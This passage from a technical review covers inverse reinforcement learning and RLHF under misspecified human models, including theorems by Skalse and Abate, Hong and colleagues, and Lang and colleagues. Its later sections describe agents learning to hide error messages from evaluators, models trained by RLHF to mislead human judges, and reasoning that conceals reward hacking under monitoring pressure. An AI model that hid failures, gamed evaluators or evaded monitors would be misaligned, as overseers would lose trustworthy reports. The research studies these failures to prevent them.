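No model will capture all such errors exactly, so the practical question is how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model becomes less accurate. Two analyses of IRL suggest opposite answers.

### How exact the model has to be

Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors. Their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treated two rewards as either equivalent or not. The 2024 paper measures how much two rewards differ, mostly with a STARC distance, which is 0 when they rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

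Let f be the model the learner assumes and g the way the person really behaves. Each turns a reward function into a policy. The learner observes the policy that g produces from the true reward, and settles on a reward from which f would produce the same policy. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. The learned reward is then always within ε of the true one.
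2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards are also at most ε apart. This excludes models that succeed only because the person's bias happens to cancel a blind spot in the model.
3. For every policy that g can produce, some reward makes f produce it too, so the learner never meets behaviour that its model rules out.
4. f and g are different, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

For a Boltzmann-rational model f, these conditions reduce to one. The model is ε-robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that changes every reward function by at most ε, so the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with slightly different preferences.

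A wrong guess about β, the number that sets how noisy the person's choices are, passes this test for any ε, because it only rescales the learned reward. Ignoring a bias may fail the test, because a student who underestimates the work may behave like an unbiased student who cares less about the deadline, even though the two want quite different things. A model that assumes optimal behaviour fails for every small ε, whatever the person does, because rewards with the same optimal policy can rank the other policies differently, which violates the second condition.

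Skalse and Abate then consider small deviations in general, assuming only that, for every possible reward, the person's policy is within some distance δ of the model's prediction. Estimating a policy from a finite sample causes errors of this kind even when the model is correct. They prove that a model tolerates all such deviations if and only if rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. Otherwise, a deviation of size δ could make a person with one reward look exactly like a person with another reward more than ε away.

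No continuous model meets this condition for any positive δ and any ε below 1, the largest possible distance. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann-rational case. For example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 repeatedly chooses between tea and coffee. They pick tea 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than coffee, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. These two rewards have the maximum STARC distance, but an error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one for the other.

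Excluding very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because rewards of 100.01 for tea and 100 for coffee produce the same behaviour as 0.01 and 0. The theorem therefore applies to any set of candidates that contains every reward function of some fixed overall size. A useful restriction would have to set a minimum strength for the person's preferences. If one drink is always worth at least 1 more than the other, the person picks their favourite at least 73% of the time, so a difference of half a percentage point cannot reverse the inference.

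### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by a few parameters, written θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The learner picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its model of the human. They measure error as the squared distance between the learned and true θ.

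They measure the error in the model by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's true behaviour:

KL = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

Here p(a) is how often the person takes action a, q(a) is how often the model predicts they will, and the sum runs over all actions. The KL divergence measures how badly the model underestimates the probability of what the person does, averaged over how often they do it. If someone picks tea 80% of the time, a model that predicts 70% has a divergence of about 0.026, and one that predicts 50% has a divergence of about 0.19. The divergence is 0 if the model is exact, and infinite if it assigns zero probability to something the person does.

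Their first theorem shows that a small error in the model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. It applies to any environment with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value. The recorded actions are even the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take.

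In an illustration by Hong and colleagues, an action is a number from 0 to 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The learner sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But the person has θ near 0 and wildly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The action 1 is the peak of this person's distribution, but the interval can be so narrow that they almost never act inside it, so the model's average error stays small. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions and those actions are unrepresentative of what the person usually does.

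Their second theorem excludes such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. Fix one action and plot the logarithm of its probability against θ. The assumption is that this curve bends downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c, both for the real person and for the model. The curve then has at most one peak, so an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises never becomes more attractive again. Under this assumption,

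average of ‖θ(learned) − θ(true)‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The average on the left is over the data sets the person might produce, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so better models of people are guaranteed to lower it.

The bound is looser when c is smaller. For a Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two options whose rewards differ by θ, the curve flattens as θ grows, because someone who already picks the better option almost every time will barely change their choices if it gets even better. If θ can range from −3 to 3, c is about 0.045 and the bound is 44 times the divergence. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the bound is about 44,000 times the divergence.

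Log-concavity can also fail for ordinary behaviour. Hong and colleagues construct a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The curve for that action has two peaks, and they warn that relying on the bound here could produce a catastrophically wrong reward without anyone knowing it.

Their experiments test whether natural biases behave as the second theorem predicts. The simplest experiment used three grids of eight by four squares, with a goal worth 3, a closer waypoint worth 1, and lava to avoid. The agent had a 30% chance of moving in a direction it had not chosen. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal, for which it considered 64 values between 1 and 4. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, which made them too keen on the distant goal, and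 others were short-sighted and too keen on the waypoint. In both cases, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 candidate values, and each data set contained 10,000 observations. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning to play.

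Hong and colleagues also collected play from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. As the imitation policy's share of the mix rose, the divergence and the error in the inferred reward fell.

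These results show that large errors are not inevitable, but the tasks made the reward easy to infer. The learner had to find a single number within a known range, and everything else about the reward was given. In the human experiment, each improvement also brought the model directly closer to the behaviour that generated the data, which a researcher who fixes one bias at a time cannot do.

### Why the two analyses disagree

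| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reward | Difference in how the rewards rank policies | Squared distance between parameters |
| Error in the model | Largest gap in behaviour over all rewards | Average KL divergence under the true reward, in the stability theorem |
| What a guarantee must cover | Every reward and every permitted deviation | The average over data sets |
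| Identifiability | Several rewards may fit the data | A single set of parameters fits best |

The two measures of reward error give opposite results in the tea and coffee example. If the learner mistakes one preference for the other, the squared error is a negligible 0.0004, but the STARC distance is 1.

The more useful verdict depends on why the person's choices are so evenly split. Someone who barely cares which of two drinks they get loses almost nothing when an assistant brings the wrong one. But a saver might choose almost at random between two pension plans because the plans are hard to compare, even though one would leave the saver much richer. We can infer only the product of β and the difference in reward from the person's choices, so a product of 0.01 could mean β = 1 and a difference of 0.01, or β = 0.001 and a difference of 10. In the second case, reversing the preference is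 a serious mistake.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have. Hong and colleagues accept that the assumption is strong but regard identifiability as a separate issue. The two are hard to separate, however, because strong log-concavity rules out partial identifiability. If changing θ in some direction leaves behaviour the same, as potential shaping does, the log-probability is flat in that direction and lacks the curvature that strong log-concavity requires.

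The stability theorem is most relevant when a designer has already reduced the reward to a few parameters that visibly affect behaviour. It doesn't apply when a learner has to infer a whole reward function from scratch, and Skalse and Abate's result better describes what can go wrong in that case. Neither theorem guarantees good performance in a new environment. Hong and colleagues chose to measure the distance between parameters partly because no such guarantee is possible when the new environment is unknown.

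### Irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour

Improving the model of human behaviour may do more than prevent errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a learner can infer more about the reward from an irrational person, if it models that person correctly, than from a perfectly rational one.

One of their examples is a driver merging onto a road. A rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, so the behaviour reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they prefer to go slowly, so the bias makes the preference observable. Errors by Boltzmann-rational evaluators are informative for the same reason, since they depend on how strongly the evaluator prefers one option to another.

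Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards. They created each kind by altering one part of a rational planner's calculation, such as the probabilities of outcomes or the weight of later rewards. After 30 observed steps, seven of the eight kinds, each at its best setting, gave better inference than rational behaviour. The exception was a bias that shrinks large gains and losses and weights losses differently from gains. Optimism, in which a person overestimates the chance of good outcomes, gave the best inference.

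The comparison favours irrationality because it uses the most informative degree of each bias, and many other degrees made inference worse. It also assumes that the learner knows the bias exactly. When the learner instead treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noise.

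### Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

If the right model is so valuable, it is natural to try to learn it from the same behaviour as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person as a pair: a reward, and a planner that turns rewards into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The learner sees only the resulting policy. At least three pairs fit any policy perfectly:

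- **Rational:** the person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the action with the most reward.
- **Anti-rational:** the person gets −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always picks the action with the least reward.
- **Indifferent:** the person values everything equally and acts this way regardless of reward.

The three explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so more data cannot distinguish them. Observing people in several environments can resolve other kinds of ambiguity, but not this one, because each planner can reproduce the person's behaviour in all of them. Any reward function can fit the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. So whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function that fits the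 behaviour.

When two theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue in three steps that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help.

1. Any explanation that fits contains enough information to produce the policy, since one only has to run its planner on its reward. It therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
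2. Each of the three explanations above consists of that program plus a few simple instructions, such as "reward whatever this program does". All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. Take the correct explanation and reverse the signs of both parts, so that the person minimises the opposite of the true reward. The result predicts the same actions and is barely longer.

The shortest program for a person's behaviour might well contain something like goals as a working part. But a preference for short programs gives the learner no reason to label that part as the reward. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because for any explanation, one could design a language that makes it short.

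Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would consider right is more complex than the three degenerate ones, because they argue that the right explanation would need a lot of detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of human bias would have to specify by how much. Even if the conjecture is false, the sign-reversal argument still implies that the learner can't tell a person's goals from their exact opposite.

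They reply that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as sensible behaviour, and which observation alone cannot supply. In one of their examples, a poker player with a strong hand calls a confident opponent. She may want to win money and call because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter him by losing and call because his confidence suggests he will win, so the same action fits opposite goals. Inspecting her reasoning could show which goal she has, but only if we knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented his confidence. Asking her would help only if we assumed that she answers honestly.

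The need for a normative assumption is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Boltzmann-rationality is already one, and people often agree about one another's mistakes, which suggests that they share some normative assumptions. The result doesn't show how weak an assumption can be while still ruling out the absurd explanations.

### Learning the bias with a little help

Shah and colleagues tested two fairly weak assumptions. They simulated 12 demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. Six acted without random noise. One of these was optimal, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or inconsistent over time in one of two ways. The other six were noisy versions of the first six. A neural network served as the planner, taking a map and a reward and producing a policy. Once the network imitated a demonstrator, the researchers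 held it fixed and adjusted the reward until the network's output matched the observed behaviour.

One version assumed that the learner knows the true reward in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks and can learn the demonstrator's biases from those tasks. The other assumed instead that demonstrators are close to optimal. It began with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Both versions also assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in every task. The table gives the share of the maximum true reward that an agent obtained by planning with the inferred reward.

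| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns the bias from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts from optimal behaviour and adjusts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network that adjusts from a random start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
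| Exact planning calculation that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The network with a random start made no assumption about rationality, and its rewards were almost worthless. Starting the search near rationality raised the score from 3% to 86%. Yet the network with a random start was better at predicting behaviour. In new layouts it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the network that started from optimal behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect this, since it implies that a learner can predict a person well without inferring what the person wants.

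Shah and colleagues are cautious about these results because they found that the inaccuracy of a neural-network planner hurt performance more than learning the bias helped. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact calculation reached 98%, about ten points above the learned planners. The table supports their view only for demonstrators without noise. With noise, the exact calculation did far worse than either learned planner, and it was also worse on average. The more serious limit is that all the demonstrators were simulated and came close to satisfying the assumptions. Real people may have different biases in different tasks, so what a learner discovers in one task may not carry over to another.

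### Demonstrators who are still learning

Most behavioural models treat the person's policy as fixed. But someone new to a streaming service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, so their early choices are weak evidence of their tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what we can infer about such a person's preferences if we observe what they choose but not how much they enjoy it.

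Their weakest assumption is that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward the person loses per step, compared with acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. From this assumption alone, the learner can infer only the best action in each state. It can do this by predicting that the person's most recent action in a state is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these predictions is at most the person's regret plus the number of states.

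A simple example proves that nothing more is possible in general. Suppose the viewer always picks thrillers. They have no regret if thrillers are the only films they enjoy, and they also have no regret if they enjoy every genre equally. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, so any estimate of how much they like comedies must be wrong in at least one of them, however long we watch. An assistant with this information could keep recommending thrillers, but it would have no basis for choosing a film if no thrillers were available.

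The learner can do better under the stronger assumption that the person is Boltzmann-rational with respect to their current estimates of how good each action is, and that these estimates converge on the truth. It can then estimate rewards by taking the logarithm of how frequently the person has chosen each action. Early mistakes matter less as the counts grow. If the person's average error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, the learner's falls at almost the same rate. The bound on the learner's error becomes weak when the person rarely takes some action, because the learner then has little evidence about it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann-rationality doesn't capture the limits on how people think.

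### How robust are comparisons?

All these results concern demonstrations. Skalse's research agenda lists the robustness of RLHF to misspecification as an open question. This matters because developers of language models rely on comparisons, and the evaluators who make them also have systematic biases.

Part of the pessimistic argument carries over. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a tiny change in returns causes only a tiny change in how often an evaluator picks each option. Two nearly indifferent evaluators with opposite preferences therefore produce almost the same data, like the tea and coffee drinkers.

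But comparisons can sometimes reveal that a model is wrong. In a single environment, a Boltzmann-rational model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, so a bias in demonstrations may be undetectable. For comparisons, the model requires the log-odds for A against C to equal the sum of those for A against B and B against C. Suppose the three trajectories A, B and C have returns of 3, 2 and 0, and the evaluator answers at random 10% of the time. The log-odds are 0.89 for A against B and 1.68 for B against C, so the model predicts 2.56 for A against C, but the true figure is 2.28. With enough data, a learner could detect this mismatch, which would show that its model is wrong.

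Other biases pass this check. If trajectory C looks impressive and the evaluator overrates it by 4, the evaluator's choices will perfectly fit a Bradley-Terry model with returns of 3, 2 and 4. The learner will then rank C first, although it is the worst trajectory, and more comparisons by the same evaluator will only make the learner more confident in this ranking.

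## Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator may overrate a trajectory because they didn't see all of it. This is common when AI agents use software tools. An agent may read web pages and run many commands in the background, while the evaluator sees a log, a summary or only the final answer. Longer tasks take longer to check in full, so evaluators increasingly rate work they have only partly seen.

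Lang and colleagues studied what RLHF teaches an agent under these conditions. In their model, the agent sees the full state of the environment, but the evaluator sees only observations, such as lines in a log. The evaluator has stable preferences and chooses between runs as the Boltzmann-rational model predicts, but has to guess from the observations what happened. The learner treats the evaluator's judgement of the observations as a judgement of the run itself.

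### How hiding an error earns reward

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install the driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, install CUDA in the usual way, or install it with a short addition to the command that discards error messages. The usual way records either success or failure in the log. If error messages are discarded, a success still appears, but after a failure the log looks exactly as if the agent had stopped after the driver.

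Installing the driver is worth 1. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The evaluator dislikes concealment, so hiding a failure subtracts another 1. Suppose the evaluator reads a log that doesn't mention CUDA and thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped after installing the driver or to have hidden a failed CUDA installation.

| What happened after the driver was in place | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Return as it looks to the evaluator |
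|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | Nothing | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installed successfully | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed and the log recorded it | Failure | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid it | Nothing | −5 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. In general, the return of a trajectory A as it looks to the evaluator is

G_obs(A) = Σ B(A′ | log of A) × G(A′).

Here B(A′ | log of A) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to trajectory A′ after reading the log of A. The sum runs over all trajectories, and G is the true return. The formula assumes that a trajectory always produces the same log. If chance affects the log, we also have to average over the possible logs.

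Under the same assumption, Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to an added constant, because the log-odds of the evaluator's choices give differences in apparent return rather than true return. The agent therefore learns the policy that looks best to the evaluator on average.

If CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, the best policy is to install it and log any errors, which has an expected return of 3.5. Hiding errors has a true expected return of 3, but it looks like 4.5 to evaluators because a hidden failure looks like −2 and a logged one looks like −4. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors.

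A little suspicion isn't enough to prevent this. An evaluator who is 80% sure that silence means a hidden failure values a silent log at 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 1 = −3.8, which is still better than −4. The agent stops hiding errors only if the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure. With r = 1 the threshold is five sixths, and if the evaluator objects more strongly to concealment, with r = 5, it falls to one half. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated feedback with various penalties and levels of suspicion, the behaviour switched exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

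### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator who is too suspicious can also make the agent worse. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. Trying openly has an expected return of −2.5, so the agent should stop after installing the driver and take its return of 1. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure assigns a value of −4.4 to the log of an agent that stopped. The evaluator rates even a visible failure higher than that, so RLHF teaches the agent to attempt the installation openly, even though it will probably fail.

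No intermediate level of suspicion solves this problem. Lang and colleagues show that if the chance of success is above zero but below one third, ordinary RLHF never teaches the agent to stop. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log. An attempt with hidden errors produces that log only when the installation fails and shows a success otherwise, so the attempt always looks better than stopping.

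To describe such failures in general, Lang and colleagues measure two errors in the evaluator's judgement. The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or zero. Averaging over the trajectories that a policy produces gives the policy's own two errors. They then define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy, for which they use the truly best one:

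- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also looks better to the evaluator.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower true return.

The agent that hides errors shows deceptive inflation, while the agent that attempts a hopeless installation to avoid suspicion shows overjustification. The second agent gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but sacrifices too much performance to do so. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

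They prove that at least one of these behaviours must occur whenever RLHF goes wrong because of the evaluator's limited view. More exactly, suppose that a trajectory always produces the same log, that the learned policy looks best but isn't truly best, and that the reference policy is truly best but doesn't look best. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

apparent return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error.

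1. The learned policy has a higher apparent return than the reference policy but a lower true return.
2. The last two terms together must therefore be larger for the learned policy, since nothing else could make up the difference.
3. So the learned policy has a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error, together with the better appearance, is deceptive inflation. A lower underestimation error, together with the lower true return, is overjustification.

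Both can happen at once. In another example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The usual command logs only errors, so if no error appears, either NumPy installed successfully or the agent never tried. A verbose option makes a successful installation visible in the log, but it also adds output that the evaluator would rather not read, which lowers the reward by 1. A successful installation adds 5 to the reward and a failed one subtracts 1, each with a 50% chance.

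The best policy is to use the usual command. But if the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, the agent learns to skip NumPy, because doing nothing looks almost as good as a success and cannot produce a visible error. This raises the overestimation error from 0 to 4.5 and lowers the underestimation error from 0.25 to 0. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the agent learns to use the verbose option.

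"Deceptive" here describes a policy's effect on the evaluator's beliefs, so the agent need not intend to deceive. Overestimation also doesn't prove that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the evaluator overestimates the best policy, and others in which the evaluator underestimates a suboptimal one. The theorem describes what changes when training goes wrong, but a developer couldn't use it as a test without knowing the true returns.

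The failures would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment. Such an evaluator would know that the agent always attempts the installation and hides failures, and would count every silent log as a failed installation. On average, the policy would then look exactly as good as it is. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic. The policy changes during training, and evaluators have to interpret silent logs using something other than exact knowledge of the policy.

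### Evidence from trained models

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early case of misled evaluators. In 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people rated its attempts from video. When the hand was only in front of the ball, they sometimes thought it was holding the ball and rewarded it. In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, a language model edited a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator wrongly concluded that the model had completed a checklist.

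Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave subjects three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct. The outputs were either computer programs or answers to questions about long passages of text. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure the subjects' mistakes in judging outputs from before and after RLHF.

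Training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the subjects accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. This matches the definition of deceptive inflation, since approval and overestimation rose together. The models were much weaker than current ones, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The subjects were also limited more by time than by access, and might have caught more errors with longer to check.

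A case in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) involves a different kind of limited view. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended. Google analysed a small existing training run to estimate the effect of putting direct training pressure on this reasoning.

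*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's report. During the run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was hacking less.

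In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden during training, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacks. The run was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may differ in other training runs.

The Google case also goes beyond the theory because Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, whereas a model writes its own reasoning and can change it directly. They leave out this harder problem, but illustrate it with a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that their investments are growing. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that optimising reward can favour breaking a safety rule whenever the reward gained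 exceeds the expected penalty from an imperfect monitor, and that more training can make the agent better at avoiding detection.

### What a learner can infer if it knows the evaluator's beliefs

One possible fix is to give the learner a model of the evaluator's limited view. If the model specifies exactly what probability the evaluator assigns to each trajectory after reading each log, the learner can treat a choice between two logs as a choice between two average returns, and search for true returns that would produce those averages.

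This works in the NumPy example. Suppose the learner knows the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success. The learner can then work out the value of a silent success in three steps.

1. The logs clearly distinguish a run in which the agent does nothing from one in which it tries to install NumPy without Python and fails. The evaluator's choices show a difference of 1, so a failure costs 1.
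2. The evaluator can also recognise a run in which the agent installs Python and then fails to install NumPy. Adding back the cost of the failure gives the return for installing Python and stopping.
3. The silent log looks 4.5 better than that. Only the 90% chance of success can account for the difference, so a success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5.

The learner can now see that skipping NumPy is worth less than it looks, and that the usual command is the best choice.

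The same method fails for CUDA. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, the learner can infer from their choices only that the two returns average 11. Both true returns are 11, but a return of 1 for a success with normal logging and 21 for a success with errors discarded would fit the choices equally well. A learner that inferred the second pair would train the agent to discard errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

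Lang and colleagues describe exactly which return functions remain possible. They arrange the evaluator's beliefs in a table, the belief matrix, with a row for each log and a column for each trajectory. The apparent return of a log is the average of all the true returns, weighted by the probabilities in its row. A change to the true returns leaves the evaluator's choices the same if its weighted average is zero in every row, as when we add 10 to the return of one successful CUDA installation and subtract 10 from the return of the other. The only other change that leaves the choices the same is adding a constant to all returns.

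The change must also be one that some reward function could produce, and changing the reward of one state alters the return of every trajectory that passes through it. This requirement makes the NumPy example solvable. Raising the return of a silent success and lowering the return of stopping could leave the average unchanged, but any change to the rewards of states that did this would also alter the return of a run that the evaluator can recognise.

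Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for whatever is left undetermined. This ambiguity can leave the learner unable to tell which policy is best, unlike potential shaping, which changes the rewards but not the best policy. More comparisons of the same logs can't remove the ambiguity.

They tested the repair in four settings with a simulated evaluator. The learner received the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of different trajectories, so the evaluator's limited view was the only difficulty left.

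| Task and chance of success | What the evaluator believes about a silent log | Best policy | Policy from ordinary RLHF | Policy when the learner models the limited view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Install and log errors | Install and hide errors | Install and hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Stop after the driver | Install and log errors | Stop after the driver |
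| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Install with the usual command | Skip NumPy | Install with the usual command |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Install with the usual command | Install with verbose output | Install with the usual command |

Modelling the limited view led to the best policy in three of the four settings, and ordinary RLHF did so in none. This count somewhat overstates the method's success, because the ambiguity is present in both CUDA settings and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. Only the NumPy results follow from the theory. Lang and colleagues also give another example in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than ordinary RLHF does. A learner that models the limited view therefore still needs a good way to choose among the return functions that fit the feedback, or a cautious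 way to act without choosing.

### When the model of beliefs is slightly wrong

In practice, a learner would know the evaluator's beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors are tolerable if the true beliefs leave no ambiguity. Let ρ be a sufficiently small limit on the error in the belief matrix, and let the learner choose the returns that best fit the evaluator's judgements under its slightly wrong beliefs. Then

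‖G(learned) − G(true)‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G(true)‖ × Q.

The double bars stand for the size of a list of returns, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The number Q depends on the environment and the evaluator's true beliefs. Halving ρ halves the bound. A small error in the returns also limits how much true return the agent can lose.

However, Q can be very large when some change to the returns would barely affect what the evaluator thinks of any log. Such a change is close to being an ambiguity. In the NumPy example, suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success and the learner assumes 91%. The learner will infer that a success is worth 4.5/0.91, or about 4.95, when the true value is 5. But if the evaluator is only 1% sure and the learner assumes 2%, the same error of one percentage point will lead the learner to infer 2.5, half the true value.

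The bound is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results on misspecified demonstrators, partly because it guarantees less. It limits only the size of errors in the returns, so policies with almost equal returns can still be ranked in the wrong order. It also assumes that the evaluator is exactly Boltzmann-rational and that only the model of their beliefs is wrong. If the evaluator also has the biases discussed in the previous section, the bound doesn't apply.

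### Modelling beliefs about features

The larger practical obstacle is writing down the belief matrix at all. In the CUDA example, it has five rows and eight columns. For a realistic agent, it would need a column for every possible course of events, and no evaluator has beliefs about all of these. Someone reading a coding agent's log might wonder whether the program works and whether the agent deleted anything important, but they wouldn't think about the contents of every file at every moment.

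Lang and Forré therefore propose modelling beliefs about features, by which they mean high-level properties of a trajectory that matter to the evaluator. Each feature has a true strength λ in the trajectory, a strength ε that the evaluator believes it has after seeing the observation, and a value v that expresses how much the evaluator likes it. Then

true return = Σ λ × v and apparent return = Σ ε × v,

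where both sums run over the features. The learner has to know ε and infer v. In the case of the robot hand, a learner that knew the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball would credit their praise to holding the ball, and would stop rewarding the hand for being in front of it.

This approach also covers people who see everything but can't judge it. Someone may see every line of a mathematical proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct. The model represents this error as a difference between their belief about the feature "correct" and that feature's true strength, just as it would if half the proof were missing.

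The learner can still face ambiguity. Suppose an evaluator cares whether a program is correct and whether it is well commented, and always believes that a program has either both properties or neither. Their feedback then reveals the combined value of the two properties but not how much each contributes. To separate them, the learner needs some observations that lead the evaluator to believe a program has only one of the properties, such as seeing a well-commented program crash. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity remains. A sufficient condition is that the evaluator's beliefs across all observations span every combination of features that can occur in the environment.

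Nobody has a list of the features that a real person uses, but Lang and Forré show that the learner's features don't have to match the evaluator's. They prove that the learner's model can replace the true one if it is complete and covers the true one. A model covers the true one if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. This holds if each of the evaluator's features is a weighted sum of the learner's features and the same linear translation also translates the beliefs correctly.

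Their preliminary proposal is to build such a model from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data. Interpretability researchers have found that sparse autoencoders can linearly translate a language model's internal activity into concepts that people understand, so a foundation model's internal features might also translate into an evaluator's. This would require the network to represent what the evaluator believes about a run, including mistaken beliefs like those that led people to praise the robot hand.

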